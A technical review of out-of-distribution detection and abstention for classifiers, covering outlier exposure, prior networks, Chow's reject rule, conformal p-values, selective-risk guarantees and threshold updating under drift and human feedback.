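| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Real outliers | Generated outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 99.9% (seen in training) | 90.1% |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0% | 100% | 99.0% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3% | 100% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7% | 99.8% (seen in training) | 25.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% | 35.0% |
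| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0% | 10.5% | 39.1% |

When the training data were house numbers, the learned uncertainty generalised to every other dataset, including random noise. When they were CIFAR-10 images, the network learned to abstain on house numbers but became slightly worse at abstaining on everything else except noise, where its performance stayed near 3%. The AUROC on TinyImageNet fell from 39.6% to 31.8%, so the network was usually more confident on those images than on CIFAR-10 images. In AlexNet, a smaller network, the AUROC on noise fell from 49.6% to 13.5%.

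Lee and colleagues suggest that house numbers don't cover the range of images in the other test sets. The variety of the outliers compared with the training data probably matters too. A network can learn to abstain on all house numbers by recognising digits, but this doesn't help it abstain on a photograph of a kitchen. CIFAR-10 photographs vary so much that a digit classifier is more likely to learn something general from them, such as that the picture contains no digit.

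The successful results also somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Lee and colleagues chose β and other training settings using 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, and they report the best test result for each method. The failures on CIFAR-10 occurred even with these advantages.

### Generating outliers at the edge of the data

No finite set of outliers can fill the space of possible images, so Lee and colleagues wanted to place them where they would be most effective. In a two-dimensional example, they drew 100 outliers from a square 100 units wide, and the classifier stayed overconfident near its training data. When they drew the 100 outliers from a square 40 units wide around the data, the classifier was confident only on the training classes. They concluded that low confidence at the edge of the data might extend to points farther away.

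Lee and colleagues adapted a generative adversarial network to produce such outliers for images. In the usual design, a generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. The generator's loss falls as its images become harder to tell from real ones. Lee and colleagues added β·D(u‖p) to that loss, so it also falls as the classifier's output on the generated images approaches uniform. The original loss favours images typical of the training data, and the added term favours images far from it, so the best compromise lies near the edge of the data. Each round of training updates the discriminator, then the generator, then the classifier.

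For CIFAR-10, training with generated outliers worked much better than training with house numbers on datasets that neither network had seen. Even with the generated outliers, the detector still accepted 61% of the LSUN scenes.

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found two problems with this approach. One is that the generator covers only part of the edge. In the original demonstration, the classifier had already been trained on outliers near the data, so the generator could reproduce them. When Vernekar and colleagues trained the classifier and generator together from the start, on two clusters of points in a plane, the generated points gathered along some stretches of the edge and left others empty.

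The other problem would remain even with perfect coverage. Hein and colleagues' theorem about ReLU networks applies whatever the training loss, so confidence can still approach 1 far from the data. Vernekar and colleagues placed outliers close to both clusters and tested the classifier on a square 100 units wide. It was highly confident at many distant points, which conflicts with the hope that low confidence spreads outwards. The result may differ from Lee and colleagues' example because of exactly where the outliers lay. The problem disappeared when the training outliers covered the whole square, but covering the whole space is rarely possible with images.

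### Outlier Exposure

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) replaces the generator with a large, varied collection of real data as the source of outliers. Its classifier loss on the outliers is the cross-entropy H(u, p), which differs from D(u‖p) only by the constant log K, so the gradient is the same as before.

The best possible output under this loss has a simple form. At an input x, let w be the share of the training weight that comes from familiar data:

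w = P_in(x) / (P_in(x) + β·P_out(x)),

where P_in and P_out are the densities of the familiar data and the outliers. Let r be the correct class probabilities for familiar inputs at x. The average loss there is proportional to

w·H(r, p) + (1 − w)·H(u, p) = H(w·r + (1 − w)·u, p),

and the smallest value is at p = w·r + (1 − w)·u. An ideal classifier would therefore mix its normal answer with the uniform distribution, in proportion to how likely x is to be an outlier.

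The formula also shows why images of the training classes do harm when they are mixed in with the outliers. Suppose cats make up 10% of a ten-class training set, and 2% of the outliers are also cats of the same kind. With β = 0.5, the ideal confidence on an unmistakable cat is 0.92 instead of 1, and with β = 2 it is 0.74. Hendrycks and colleagues include 300,000 outlier images in their code release, *outlier exposure*. They removed images that belong to CIFAR classes or to the classes in Places and LSUN, two scene collections that researchers use for testing.

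### Targets that keep some resemblance

Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOE* that a uniform target erases an outlier's resemblance to particular classes, which they call over-softening. A school bus, for example, looks more like a truck than like a cat, but a uniform target gives both classes the same probability. Their method, Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE), replaces the uniform target with a softened copy of the classifier's own output, softmax(z/T), where the temperature T is above 1 and is learned during training.

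Suppose a classifier gives a school bus logits of 0, 1 and 4 for "cat", "dog" and "truck". Its output is (0.02, 0.05, 0.94). With T = 4, the target is (0.20, 0.26, 0.54), which is much less confident but still favours "truck". The loss has one term that pulls the output towards this target and another that pulls the softened copy towards uniform. After training, the detector uses the output without the temperature.

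The theory behind AOE is weaker than the experiments. Wan and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gap between the average scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and show that excessive softening lowers this bound. But a higher upper bound doesn't guarantee a larger gap. They also prove that a single update with a softened target shrinks the difference between the top two logits by less than an update with a uniform target. However, the softened target changes with the output, and the two can match only when all the logits are equal. For an outlier considered alone, AOE therefore approaches the same uniform output as training with a uniform target, but more slowly.

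The table gives their AUROCs on the OpenOOD benchmark, using the maximum softmax probability for ordinary training. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Outlier Exposure | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 88.0% | 94.8% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 90.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 80.3% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
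| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near-OOD | 83.3% | 84.5% | 85.6% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far-OOD | 90.1% | 88.2% | 89.2% |

AOE's largest gain over Outlier Exposure was on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100. A fixed temperature of 4.5 did almost as well there, averaging 85.5%, but its results varied about ten times as much from run to run.

On far-OOD images for ImageNet-200, both methods did worse than ordinary training. T2FNorm, a training method that uses no outliers, reached 93.4%. Wan and colleagues conclude that training with outliers generally beats the alternatives, which is true of their CIFAR results but not of these ImageNet-200 results.

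### Adding a "none of these" class

A developer can also give the outliers their own class, so that the classifier has K + 1 outputs and abstains when the extra output is high. Rudner and Toner's objection about unrepresentative examples applies equally to the confidence loss and Outlier Exposure.

Ideally, a classifier with an extra class gives more information than one trained with Outlier Exposure. It would assign probability 1 − w to the extra class and w·r to the others. Dividing the extra class's probability equally among the other K classes gives the ideal output under Outlier Exposure, but this can obscure the reason for low confidence. With K = 10, an output of 0.55 for "cat" and 0.05 for each other class could come from an image that has an even chance of being an outlier, but is certainly a cat if it is not one. It could also come from a familiar image whose label is uncertain.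 The extra class would have a probability of 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) similarly argues that many methods that train on outliers estimate combinations of the same few quantities. For CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure had an average AUROC of 90.2% over the test sets. A classifier with an extra class averaged 88.5% or 90.2%, depending on how the score was computed from its outputs. The score with the lower average was better at detecting house numbers (97% against 90%) but much worse at detecting CIFAR-10 images (61% against 75%).

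Other comparisons reached different conclusions about which method is better, probably because they used very different outliers. Lee and colleagues tried an extra class with house numbers as the outliers. It caught 99.6% of the house numbers but none of the TinyImageNet or LSUN images, while the confidence loss caught about 10% of those images. They attribute the failure to overfitting. Vernekar and colleagues used outliers close to the data and found the opposite. Their classifier assigned distant points to the extra class, including those on which the confidence loss had failed. They explain that one class always ends up dominating in the outermost regions, and that the extra class's logit can come to grow fastest there, though they acknowledge that nothing guarantees it will.

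In a follow-up, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019), the same group generated outliers that better cover the edge of the training data. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs it, to learn the surface on which the training images lie. Some of the outliers are training images pushed off this surface at a right angle, and others lie on it in sparse regions around the edge of a class. When the classifier was trained on MNIST and tested on handwritten letters, the FPR95 was 1.6%, compared with 31% for Lee and colleagues' method. This experiment changed both the outliers and the type of loss, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

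### Prior networks

A prior network also separates ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) introduced the idea of predicting a distribution over possible softmax outputs instead of a single one. This is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number per class, called a concentration. Dividing each concentration by their sum gives the average softmax output. The sum, called the precision, controls how tightly the possible outputs cluster around that average.

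With three classes, concentrations of (100, 1, 1) mean the network is confident of the first class. With (34, 34, 34), nearly all possible outputs are close to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which suits a familiar input that could belong to any class. With (1, 1, 1), every possible output is equally likely, which suits an unfamiliar input. The last two have the same average softmax output, but their precisions are 102 and 3.

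The network computes each concentration as the exponential of a logit, so the log of the precision is the negative energy. Training on outliers sets a target for this quantity, which ordinary cross-entropy does not constrain.

For a training image of class c, the target has a concentration of 101 for c and 1 for every other class. For an outlier, all the concentrations are 1. The original method minimised the forward KL divergence, D(target‖prediction). Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, show that this goes wrong when the same kind of input appears with different labels.

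Consider a pen stroke that annotators label "1" half the time and "7" half the time. To keep the example simple, let these be the only two classes. The targets are then T₁ with concentrations (101, 1) and T₂ with (1, 101). If M is the prediction, the average forward loss is

½D(T₁‖M) + ½D(T₂‖M) = D(½T₁ + ½T₂ ‖ M) + constant.

The combined target, ½T₁ + ½T₂, has one peak near certainty of a 1 and another near certainty of a 7. The forward divergence is very large if M assigns little probability where the target assigns a lot, so M has to cover both peaks. The best fit has concentrations of about (0.21, 0.21), and its precision is even lower than that of the target for outliers.

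With the arguments reversed, the average loss is

½D(M‖T₁) + ½D(M‖T₂) = D(M‖T̄) + constant,

where T̄ is proportional to the square root of T₁·T₂. Multiplying Dirichlet densities adds their exponents, so T̄ is a Dirichlet distribution whose concentrations are the averages of the originals, (51, 51). It has a single narrow peak at equal probabilities, which is the right description of an ambiguous stroke.

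Malinin and Gales use mutual information to detect unfamiliar inputs. Mutual information is the entropy of the average output minus the average entropy of the possible outputs, and it is high when the possible outputs differ.

| Input | Training loss | Concentrations | Precision | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous stroke | Forward KL | (0.21, 0.21) | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Ambiguous stroke | Reverse KL | (51, 51) | 102 | 0.005 |
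| Unfamiliar image | Either | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.19 |

After training with the forward KL divergence, a detector would refuse a familiar but ambiguous input before an unfamiliar one. Malinin and Gales saw this in an artificial dataset with three overlapping classes, where mutual information was higher along the borders between classes than outside the data. They add that the forward divergence is a sensible loss when the correct distribution over outputs is known for each input, but a dataset normally supplies only labels.

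On real images, the choice of direction affected classification more than detection. The error rate on CIFAR-10 was 14.7% with forward training and 7.5% with reverse training, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary network. The AUROC for detecting house numbers was 97.8% with forward training and 98.2% with reverse training. The difference was larger on LSUN, where the AUROCs were 91.6% and 95.7%.

### Choosing the outliers

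Malinin and Gales also trained a prior network on CIFAR-100, with TinyImageNet as the outliers. It detected LSUN scenes with an AUROC of 100%, but CIFAR-10 photographs with only 58%. An ensemble of five ordinary networks, trained without outliers, reached 77% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the prior network's low score to the outlier data and to its not having fully learned the hundred CIFAR-100 classes.

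A network may also learn to recognise the source of the outliers, as Lee and Kang's fitted detectors did. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that detectors trained this way tend to overfit to style differences between datasets. The CIFAR-100 results in *AOE* may be an example, since Outlier Exposure raised the AUROC by 8 points on near-OOD images but by less than 4 on far-OOD images, which should have been easier to detect. The training outliers were TinyImageNet photographs, and one near-OOD test set contained TinyImageNet photographs of other classes.

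*Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) guards against this by dividing its OOD datasets into groups and never using the same group for both training and testing.

Training on outliers works best when the task is narrow and the outliers are varied. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a network to classify photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases, with 1,600 photographs of assorted objects as outliers. The table gives accuracy, averaged equally over the five classes, and AUROC on three datasets that the network had not seen.

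| Method | Accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 93.4% | 48% | 78% | 42% |
| Separate yes/no output per class, no outliers | 94.2% | 75% | 84% | 79% |
| Outlier Exposure | 93.6% | 87% | 93% | 83% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 92.3% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| Extra class | 94.4% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

Energy fine-tuning penalises familiar images whose energy is above one limit and outliers whose energy is below another. It also changed the network's features, and a score based on the distance to the five nearest training images improved from 81% to 98% on flowers. Li and colleagues' objection that a classifier's features may not separate its own classes from anything else is therefore weaker for networks trained on suitable outliers.

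Shah treats the extra class as an upper bound because it assumes labelled outliers are available when training starts, but Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 images. The comparison is also uneven because Shah trained the extra-class network from general-purpose weights, with a separate yes/no output for each class, but only fine-tuned the other two from the finished leaf classifier. The second row shows that the yes/no outputs made a large difference by themselves, so the near-perfect scores are not due to the extra class alone.

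Varied outliers are sometimes hard to find. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the examples of translating from a less widely spoken language and detecting machine faults by sound, where recordings of faults are scarce. One alternative is to use the unlabelled inputs that a deployed system collects, which mix familiar and unfamiliar ones. Shah tested one such method, WOODS, on a mixture that was about half outliers. Its AUROCs were between 76% and 87%, better than ordinary training but below Outlier Exposure on all three datasets.

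Researchers are also looking for losses that make better use of the available outliers. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, learn one set of directions in feature space that reconstructs familiar images well and another that reconstructs outliers well. An input's score is the difference between its two reconstruction errors, so the method does not depend on making the softmax output uniform.

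### The cost in accuracy

Accuracy on familiar images usually falls only slightly. In Wan and colleagues' tests, Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 94.6% on CIFAR-10, from 77.3% to 76.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 86.4% to 85.8% on ImageNet-200. AOE recovered part of the loss on the CIFAR datasets and all of it on ImageNet-200. In Lee and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 81.4% with generated outliers, and the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy shrank from 18 points to 15.

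More aggressive methods can reduce accuracy much more. DOE, which transforms the outliers during training to make them harder to detect, lowered accuracy on ImageNet-200 to 79.9%, and its near-OOD AUROC was slightly below that of ordinary training.

These figures come from successful training runs. When Shah combined a heavy outlier penalty with a high learning rate, Outlier Exposure pushed the network towards uniform outputs on apple leaves as well as on outliers. An early attempt with WOODS cut validation accuracy by 20%. Training from scratch with outliers, which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, was unstable on a dataset of about 10,000 images. Shah got stable results by starting from a trained classifier, lowering the learning rate and training briefly on classification alone before adding the outliers.

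## Choosing when to abstain

A score works as a defence only when the developer sets a threshold for refusing to answer. The best threshold depends on how much wrong answers and refusals cost. If a wrong answer costs £50, the system should refuse far more often when a human check costs £2 than when it costs £20. For inputs that resemble the training data, a rule from the 1950s gives the best threshold exactly.

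### Chow's rule

Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer nothing and a refusal c. If the classifier answers with class k, it is wrong with probability 1 − p_k, where p_k is the true probability of class k for that input. This is also the expected cost of answering, and it is lowest for the most probable class. The system should therefore abstain when

1 − max p > c, or equivalently max p < 1 − c.

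*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces this rule to C. K. Chow's 1957 work. In the example, a £2 check gives c = 0.04, so the system answers only when the top class has a probability of at least 0.96. A £20 check lowers the threshold to 0.6. With ten classes, the top probability is always at least 0.1, so the system should never abstain if c is 0.9 or more.

The rule doesn't require exact probabilities, only that the classifier place each input on the correct side of the threshold. If c is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96.

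Chow's rule fails on OOD inputs because it assumes that the input belongs to one of the known classes. Suppose a photograph has a 95% chance of showing a teapot and a 5% chance of showing a cat. A classifier trained only on cats, dogs and horses has to leave out the teapot and rescale the other probabilities, so even a perfect one gives "cat" a probability of 1. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example in which all the known classes are equally likely. The rescaled output is then uniform whether the chance of an unknown class is 1% or 99%, so no threshold on the top probability can separate the two cases.

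### Error and coverage

Developers often can't assign a numerical penalty to a refusal, but they may know what error rate they can tolerate. They can then plot the error rate among answered inputs, called the selective risk, against coverage. Each threshold gives one point on the curve.

Setting a minimum coverage is closely related to setting a penalty for each refusal. *AbstainGNN* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a minimum coverage and shows that the penalty appears as the Lagrange multiplier of that constraint, which measures how much the optimal loss changes when the constraint is relaxed slightly. In practice, the curve of errors against coverage shows how many errors each further refusal prevents.

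Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, report results for an ImageNet classifier that abstains when its maximum softmax probability is low. It was wrong on 9.9% of the images it answered at 65% coverage, and on 4.7% at 49% coverage. For every hundred images, the lower coverage added 16 refusals and reduced errors from 6.4 to 2.3. About one in four of those refusals prevented an error, so they were worthwhile if c was below 0.25. Reducing coverage further, to 26%, prevented only one error for every 12 additional refusals.

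### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

If a developer tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best error rate on a test sample, that error rate will be too optimistic. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure accounts for this. The developer chooses a target error rate r and a small probability δ that the guarantee of meeting that target may fail, then takes m labelled examples that the classifier was not trained on.

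1. Sort the examples by confidence and set a trial threshold at the middle one.
2. Count the errors among the examples above the threshold.
3. Find the true error rate b at which so few errors would occur with a probability of only δ/k, where k is log₂ m rounded up. This is an upper bound on the error rate.
4. If b is below r, lower the threshold to answer more inputs. Otherwise raise it.
5. Repeat k times, halving the range of possible thresholds each time.

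Each of the k bounds fails with probability at most δ/k, so the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. The procedure works with any confidence score, but a score that ranks inputs badly lowers coverage.

For ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 25,000 images to set the threshold and another 25,000 to test it, with δ = 0.1%. The table gives the coverage on the test images. In the top-5 task, an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the classifier's five most probable classes.

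| Target error rate | Coverage, top-1 | Coverage, top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26% | 59% |
| 5% | 49% | 88% |

Their main result is a guarantee, with 99.9% probability, of at most 2% error on the top-5 task at nearly 60% coverage. The error rate on the test images was 1.9%. However, the published counts support a slightly weaker guarantee. When they set the threshold, the classifier made about 269 errors on the 14,845 images it accepted, and their formula gives a bound of about 2.3% for those counts at 99.9% confidence.

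The choice of score also mattered. At 60% coverage on the top-1 task, the error rate was 10% with the maximum softmax probability. It was more than 20% with a score that measures how much the network's answer varies when it is run repeatedly with random parts switched off.

The guarantee assumes that the inputs the system receives in use come from the same distribution as the labelled examples. Suppose 5% of inputs are OOD and the system answers them as often as it answers ID ones. Every answer to an OOD input is wrong, so an error rate of 2% on ID inputs becomes an overall rate of 0.95 × 2% + 5% = 6.9%, and the procedure would not detect the increase.

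### Thresholds from familiar data

Developers usually set an OOD detector's threshold more simply. They score a held-out set of ID inputs and pick the value that 95% of the scores fall below. About 5% of future ID inputs will then score above it, as long as the ID distribution does not change.

Setting the threshold so that the detector needlessly refuses 5% of ID inputs does not limit how many OOD inputs it misses. Suppose ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that the threshold is 1.64. If OOD scores are also normal with the same standard deviation, the detector wrongly accepts 0.9% of OOD inputs when their mean score is 4, but 74% when it is 1. The developer sees the same threshold and the same rate of needless refusals in both cases.

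The miss rate can be high on benchmarks. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) cites OpenOOD results in which thresholds set this way accepted between 60% and 96% of OOD inputs. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) gives a range of 32% to 91% for detectors on CIFAR-10.

With a small held-out set, the 95% point is itself uncertain. A conformal p-value accounts for this by ranking each new input among n held-out ID inputs, called the calibration set:

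p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1).

The system abstains when p is at most 0.05. If the new input is ID, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that the system abstains needlessly is at most 5%. This holds for any scoring function and any size of calibration set. With the calibration scores 1 to 20 from the first detector example, an input at 18.5 has p = 3/21 ≈ 0.14, and the system answers. An input at 25 has p = 1/21 ≈ 0.048, and the system abstains. With fewer than 19 calibration scores, p is always above 0.05, so the system never abstains.

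Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, stress that this guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, while a developer usually has just one. With 99 calibration scores, the true rate of needless refusals will usually lie between 2% and 10%. With 999, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values, valid for all but a chosen share of calibration sets, but these catch fewer OOD inputs.

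They also warn against combining conformal p-values into a batch test by Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. The p-values are correlated because they all depend on the same calibration set. If the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set, a nominal 5% false-alarm rate becomes 20.5%.

### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD. At its chosen threshold, it accepts 95% of the ID inputs and abstains on half of the OOD ones.

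| | Answered | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| OOD | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 9,455 | 545 | 10,000 |

Only 50 of the 545 refused inputs, or about 9%, are OOD, so a person who reviews them will see about ten ordinary inputs for every OOD one. Abstaining has reduced the OOD share of the answered inputs only from 1% to 0.5%.

The detector may still be worth using. Its 545 refusals carry a total penalty of 545c and prevent at least 50 wrong answers, so they reduce the overall penalty if c is below 50/545, or about 0.09. This threshold is higher if some of the 495 refused ID inputs would also have received wrong answers.

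A developer who wants most refusals to be justified can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of ID inputs among the refusals. For a target rate q, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m, and refuses the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values this procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below q on average, even though the p-values are correlated.

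The requirement is hard to meet when OOD inputs are rare. To refuse 55 of the 10,000 inputs with q = 10%, the procedure needs 55 p-values of 0.00055 or less, which takes at least 1,800 calibration inputs. The score must also be much better, because the detector in the table refuses 495 ID inputs to catch 50 OOD ones and would have to catch as many while refusing only about five ID inputs.

### Likely errors and unfamiliar inputs together

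A system should refuse an ID input that it will probably misclassify as well as an OOD input, and developers often use a single threshold for both. Extending Chow's rule shows what this loses. Let π be the share of inputs that are OOD, and let g(x) be the density of OOD inputs at x divided by the density of ID inputs there. The odds that x is OOD are then ρ·g(x), where ρ = π/(1 − π). The answer is right only if x is ID and the top class is correct, which has probability max p/(1 + ρ·g(x)). Abstaining when this is below 1 − c means abstaining when

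(1 − max p) + (1 − c)·ρ·g(x) > c.

The first term is the chance of an ordinary mistake, and the second reflects unfamiliarity. Suppose c = 0.2 and π = 1%. An input with a 15% chance of an ordinary mistake and g = 10 has a 9% chance of being OOD. A 20% threshold on either risk alone would let the input through, but together they give a 23% chance of a wrong answer, so the system should abstain.

Narasimhan and colleagues derive a general rule of this form, which reduces to Chow's rule when OOD inputs carry no penalty. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, find the same weighted sum when the developer sets a minimum acceptance rate for ID inputs instead of a penalty for refusals. They conclude that any detector with a single score is suboptimal for the combined task unless its score equals this sum.

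The difficulty is estimating g. Franc and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably learn the best rule from ID data alone without assumptions about the distributions. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore offer a version that uses an existing OOD score in place of g, which assumes that the score tracks the density ratio.

Franc and colleagues instead use unlabelled inputs that the system collects in operation. At any x, the density of these inputs divided by the density of ID inputs is 1 − π + π·g(x), so a model trained to tell the two sets apart also gives an estimate of g. In their experiments, this method beat the existing detectors on the combined task. Like the dual KL estimate of Garg and colleagues, it needs a sample of the unfamiliar inputs before it can recognise them.

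### Tuning without OOD data

Many detectors have settings besides the threshold, such as the level at which they cap unusually large features. Developers often choose these settings using a set of OOD images, and Lee and Kang's experiments showed how much this can inflate results when the test images come from the same source. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of several leading detectors changed depending on which OpenOOD dataset was used to tune them.

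Their alternative uses only the training data. They remove some classes at random, train a new network on the rest, and treat the removed classes as OOD. After repeating this with other random choices, they pick the settings with the best average AUROC and apply them to the original network. For CIFAR-10 they removed between one and five classes, with ten random choices for each number, so they trained 50 extra networks. Each experiment took about half an hour on a workstation, but would take much longer for large models.

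Tuning on held-out classes had the clearest benefit over tuning on random noise or adversarial images for detectors with several settings. One detector with seven settings, trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, had an AUROC of 68% after tuning on noise and 83% after tuning on held-out classes. For detectors with a single setting, the three methods gave similar results.

Mondal and colleagues also compared tuning on held-out classes with tuning on OpenOOD's designated images, and describe the results as generally comparable. On the two ImageNet benchmarks, however, held-out classes gave a slightly higher AUROC on near-OOD images in eight of ten comparisons and a lower one on far-OOD images in all ten, by up to 3.4 points. This is plausible because a removed dog breed resembles the remaining classes much more than a texture does. A developer who expects inputs very different from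 the training classes could add some to the tuning set.

The method doesn't choose the threshold, which the developer still has to set from ID scores or from costs.

### When ordinary data change

A threshold set at the 95% point of last year's scores may no longer accept 95% of this year's ordinary inputs. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives an example from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. Doku trained a model on early ratings and recorded the level that its prediction error exceeded on only 5% of them. The error exceeded that level on 14% of later ratings. In the base-rate example, a rise from 5% to 14% would increase needless refusals from 495 to 1,386.

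Drift probably explains only part of the increase. Doku set the cut-off on the same ratings the model had learned from, and models usually make smaller errors on their training data. A held-out calibration set avoids that problem, but the developer still has to replace the set when the data change.

Drift can also make the score rank inputs wrongly, and a new threshold can't correct that. Doku's theorem gives the condition under which raising the threshold never lowers accuracy among the answered inputs. For every range of confidence, accuracy within the range must be no higher than accuracy above it. Accuracy above a low threshold is a weighted average of accuracy above a higher threshold and accuracy between the two. Raising the threshold removes the inputs in between, which improves the average only if they are less accurate than the inputs above them.

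Doku tested this on the film ratings, measuring confidence by the number of past ratings. The table gives the typical prediction error, in stars, as the system abstained on more of its least confident predictions.

| Share refused | New users | Later ratings | Later ratings, by model disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.008 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.001 |

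For new users, the uncertainty comes from a lack of data, which the number of past ratings measures well. For later ratings, tastes have changed, and a film with thousands of old ratings can be as hard to predict as one with ten. Using this count to refuse 25% of the predictions for later ratings made the remaining predictions worse on average than refusing none. The last column shows the results of abstaining based on disagreement among five models trained from different random starting points, which helped in almost every case.

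Confident errors on OOD inputs violate the same condition. If a network gives scaled-up noise a confidence of 0.999, as those studied by Hein and colleagues did, raising the threshold removes ordinary inputs first, so noise makes up a growing share of the inputs the network still answers.

Developers can check the condition with little effort by sorting recent labelled inputs into confidence bands and comparing each band's accuracy. In one of Doku's advertising datasets, hand-chosen weights produced a low-confidence band in which 9.3% of sessions led to a purchase or similar action, compared with 6.9% in the medium band. A fitted model using the same information put the bands in the right order. The check can't detect failures on inputs missing from the recent sample, so it is more useful for gradual drift than for rare OOD inputs.

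### Updating the threshold from human feedback

If people review the refused inputs anyway, the system can use their labels to estimate how many OOD inputs it misses. Vishwakarma and colleagues use this to keep the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts below a limit such as 5%. The system starts by refusing every input, and an expert labels each one ID or OOD. Once it starts accepting inputs, experts also check a random share of those. If they check one in five, each OOD input they find there counts as five, to account for the accepted inputs nobody checked.

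The system uses these counts to estimate what share of OOD inputs each possible threshold would accept. It adds a safety margin to each estimate to allow for chance, then chooses the most permissive threshold that stays within the limit. The margin remains valid however often the system updates the threshold. The developer fixes the share of missed OOD inputs, and the number of needless refusals depends on how good the score is, which reverses the usual arrangement.

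The formal guarantee needs a lot of feedback. With a thousand candidate thresholds and a 10% allowance for failure, the margin in the theorem falls to 5% only after experts have identified about 18,000 OOD inputs. If 1% of inputs are OOD, people would have to review 1.8 million inputs before the system could accept any on its own. The experiments in *ASAT* are more favourable because 20% of the inputs were OOD and they used a smaller margin with hand-tuned constants.

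Yamada and colleagues update the score as well as the threshold by training a small network on the features of inputs that people have identified as OOD. On CIFAR-10, both methods kept the share of accepted OOD inputs below 5%. When the starting score was energy, updating it eventually raised the acceptance rate for ID inputs by more than 40% compared with updating the threshold alone.

Yamada and colleagues then changed the kind of OOD data after 50,000 inputs. When the new kind was harder to tell from ID data, the system exceeded the 5% limit until it had collected enough new examples. At first, it exceeded the limit by more with the updated score, which had been tuned to the old kind. Using only recent feedback shortened the time over the limit but widened the safety margin. The guarantee doesn't cover such changes. They also leave mistaken reviewers and covariate shift as open problems.

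### What happens after a refusal

The cost c in Chow's rule has to include the cost of the fallback's mistakes. Suppose a human check costs 2% as much as a wrong answer, and the reviewer is wrong on 5% of the refused inputs. Then c is 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07, and the system should answer whenever its top probability is at least 0.93. If the refused inputs are harder and the reviewer is wrong on 30% of them, c rises to 0.32 and the threshold falls to 0.68. Developers should measure the reviewer's accuracy on refused inputs, because these are likely to be harder than average.

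The fallback also has to be available in time. A film site can show its most popular titles instead of a personal recommendation, one default Doku suggests. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver. This works only if the driver is awake and has time to react. Where nobody can take over, the developer needs an automatic action, such as slowing down, that is safe even when the right answer is unknown.

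Reviewers can work faster if they know why the system refused. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) explains refusals by linear models that add up weighted features and abstain when the total falls between two thresholds. The method finds the smallest set of feature values that forces a refusal whatever the other features are. For a loan application, this might be the applicant's income and existing debt. The explanation shows what made the case borderline, but not whether the application is unlike any in the training data.

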